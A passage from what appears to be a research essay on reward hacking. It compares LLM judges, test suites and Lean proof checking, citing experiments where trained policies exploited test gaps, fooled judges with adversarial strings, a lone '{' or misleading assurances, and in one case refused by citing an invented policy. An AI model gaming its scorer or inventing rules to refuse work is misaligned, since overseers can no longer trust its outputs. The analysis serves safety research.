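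These wrong programs had all passed a test suite with gaps, and no judge had selected them for being convincing. They still misled strong readers, but more tests exposed them. Running a program is therefore a better second check than reading it, whether a test suite or a judge missed the error the first time.

Wen and colleagues' programming experiment is hard to fit into the proposed distinction. The reward came from two tests, so its errors depended only on which inputs those tests omitted, yet human evaluators approved more of the wrong programs after training. The evaluators' own simple tests largely repeated the check that the programs had already passed, while the full test suite caught the programs' errors.

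### Proofs that people read and proofs that Lean checks

The contrast is clearer in mathematics, where the same theorem can have both a proof written for readers and a formal proof that a program checks. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with results on 372 problems. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on. OpenAI withdrew all three the next day and revised 14 others. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, told Retraction Watch that he suspected more errors would be found.

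*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 42 per cent of the results came with a complete Lean proof. Lean would reject a formal proof if a wrong sign broke a step, however natural the surrounding argument looked. It relies on a small trusted core, and users can export a proof and check it independently (de Moura, *Lean*, 2026). According to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), this reduces the need for mathematicians to check the same proof repeatedly by hand.

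The three withdrawn manuscripts probably had no complete Lean proof of their main results. With such a proof, OpenAI could have corrected the written argument and kept the theorem. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) quotes the release documentation, which warned that some results without a formal proof "could have issues".

The withdrawals illustrate how checking an ordinary proof differs from checking a Lean proof. A reader has to follow every step of an ordinary proof, and one slip can invalidate other papers that depend on it. With a Lean proof, the reader has to check the formal statement and the definitions it uses. The withdrawals do not show that readers can't catch such errors, since this one came to light within a day, or that a judge caused it, since mathematicians make sign errors without being trained against one.

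Someone still has to judge whether the formal statement matches the intended theorem. Suppose the intended theorem is that for every number there is a larger prime. If the formal version says "for some number" instead of "for every number", the proof takes one line, because 2 is prime and larger than 1. Lean correctly accepts that proof, as would any other sound proof checker. When Leech and colleagues wrote, four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that OpenAI's formal statements matched the original problems.

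Gupta and Joshi's survey cites *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026), an audit of five collections of formal problems that reported 4,833 findings. The findings included statements that were trivially true because their conditions could never hold, and others that nobody could prove. The survey also covers *JURY-RL* (2026), in which a system translated answers into Lean before trying to prove them. Only 84.5 per cent of the answers it accepted were correct, even though Lean had checked every proof.

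Who writes the formal statement matters a great deal. If a developer writes it before training, the policy can earn a reward only by proving it. If the policy writes the statement too, it can choose one that is easy to prove and looks close enough to the original. A judge must then decide whether the two match, and training can select for statements that mislead the judge, even though Lean checks every proof correctly.

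### Closing gaps

The errors in the MBPP tests were concentrated in a few problems. Zhang sampled 16 programs per problem from the model before training and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the generated ones. These counts predicted well the problems on which wrong programs would later be rewarded. Repairing the test suites of 18 of the 250 problems would remove about half of the accepted errors.

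Developers still have to choose which errors to repair. In the multiplication experiment, patches that removed the same number of errors led to true accuracies that differed by as much as 38 percentage points. Removing a mistake that the network repeated across many questions raised true accuracy far more than removing scattered mistakes.

Judges can improve in a similar way, but new weaknesses tend to replace the old ones. *AdvJudge-Zero*, another experiment in Gupta and Joshi's survey, searched for strings that made a judge accept wrong answers, then retrained the judge to reject them. This reduced the average number of accepted errors during training from 655 to 42 and prevented every collapse. But a new search found strings that worked on the retrained judges between 8.75 and 31 per cent of the time. When Lyu and colleagues blocked individual patterns, they found that policies adapted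 too.

But wrong programs can also be tailored to tests. The survey cites an attack on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems. The attacker wrote wrong patches that passed the tests on 18.4 per cent of the sampled tasks with one attempt, and on 28.5 per cent when it could revise its patches after failing. Any finite suite leaves some inputs untested, so after one gap is closed, others may remain.

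One advantage of tests over judges is that, if a program must pass every test, adding a test can only shrink the set of accepted programs. The new test may wrongly reject a correct program, but it can't make the suite accept a wrong program it used to reject. Retraining a judge can change any of its verdicts and make some of them worse. When Huang and colleagues fine-tuned their judge, it became more accurate on ordinary answers. But it went from accepting 21.7 per cent to 35.0 per cent of wrong answers that opened with misleading text, such as an assurance that the answer was correct.

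An unchanged judge may become less reliable as the model it judges improves. *Variation in Verification* (2026) found that the share of wrong outputs rejected by a judge without a reference answer fell from 68 to 17 per cent as the models producing them became stronger. A test suite can also miss more errors from a stronger model if those errors affect only unusual inputs, but each test remains just as hard to pass.

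### Learning one trick or learning to satisfy the scorer

The difference between judges and tests would matter less if training gave a policy a general tendency to produce whatever its scorer accepts. The policy would then exploit gaps in a test suite or weaknesses in a judge, depending on which one set the reward.

There is no sign of this in the MBPP results, because the policies kept making the mistakes they had made before training. The train puzzles are more suggestive, because Helff and colleagues tested finished models as well as their own trained copies. GPT-5 models and Olmo 3, which had been through reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, sometimes listed the trains, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Ministral, which had not, never did. OpenAI probably didn't train GPT-5 on this checker, so its models are unlikely to have learned to list the trains from these puzzles.

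The lists also appeared mainly on hard puzzles. Across all models, 458 of the 498 came from the ten hardest of the twenty levels. GPT-5-mini produced none at its lowest reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high.

These figures could reflect a general tendency to satisfy the scorer or a simpler habit of listing the examples when the model finds no rule. The models also differ in many ways besides whether they had this kind of training. The controlled run shows that training against a checker can produce this behavior, but not whether a policy that learned it would look for a different weakness under another scorer.

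### Two questions instead of one distinction

Gupta and Joshi conclude that the harm from an error depends mainly on whether the policy can find and reproduce it. One alternative to the view that judges and test suites fail in different ways adds a second factor, whether an independent check can expose the error. On this alternative view, once both factors are known, it makes no difference whether a judge reads the output or a test suite runs it.

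| Case | Can the policy trigger the error? | Can an independent check expose it? |
|---|---|---|
| Gaps in the MBPP tests | Mostly through mistakes it already makes | Yes, more tests |
| Listing trains instead of finding a rule | Yes, across the benchmark | Yes, renaming the trains |
| A lone "{" as an answer | Yes, once it finds the trick | Yes, a rule or a glance |
| Programs written for two simple tests | Yes | The full suite does, but people often miss it |
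| A refusal that cites an invented policy | Yes | A person does, but two larger judges missed it |
| A Lean proof of the wrong statement | Only if it can influence the statement | Yes, comparing the statement with the problem |

The two questions are a better way to sort these cases than the distinction between judges and test suites. The lone "{" would persuade nobody, so it is more like the list of trains than a false argument. The programs written for two simple tests came from a test-based reward, but they caused the trouble that, according to the original argument, should come from judges.

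A known weakness in a judge may do no harm if the policy fails to exploit it. Huang and colleagues used a judge that accepted empty symbols 23.6 per cent of the time before fine-tuning and 29.5 per cent afterwards, but the policy exploited only the fine-tuned version. They suggest that their policy was too weak to exploit the original, so a stronger one might have succeeded.

Errors by a judge are often harder to detect than gaps in a test suite. A program can be run on new inputs, and a mathematical answer can be compared with a key, and neither check is affected by how convincing the output looks. An essay, a design or an argument about evidence usually has to be checked by another reader, and that person or model may find the same things convincing. Extra time, sources or expertise can make the second reading more independent, but they don't guarantee that it will catch what the first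 reader missed.

The difference in kind between judge errors and test-suite gaps therefore comes more from the tasks than from the scorers. A judge that compares answers with a key can be fooled badly, but a simple program can catch its errors. A judge of essays may make fewer obvious mistakes, but the developer has no comparable way to find the ones it makes.
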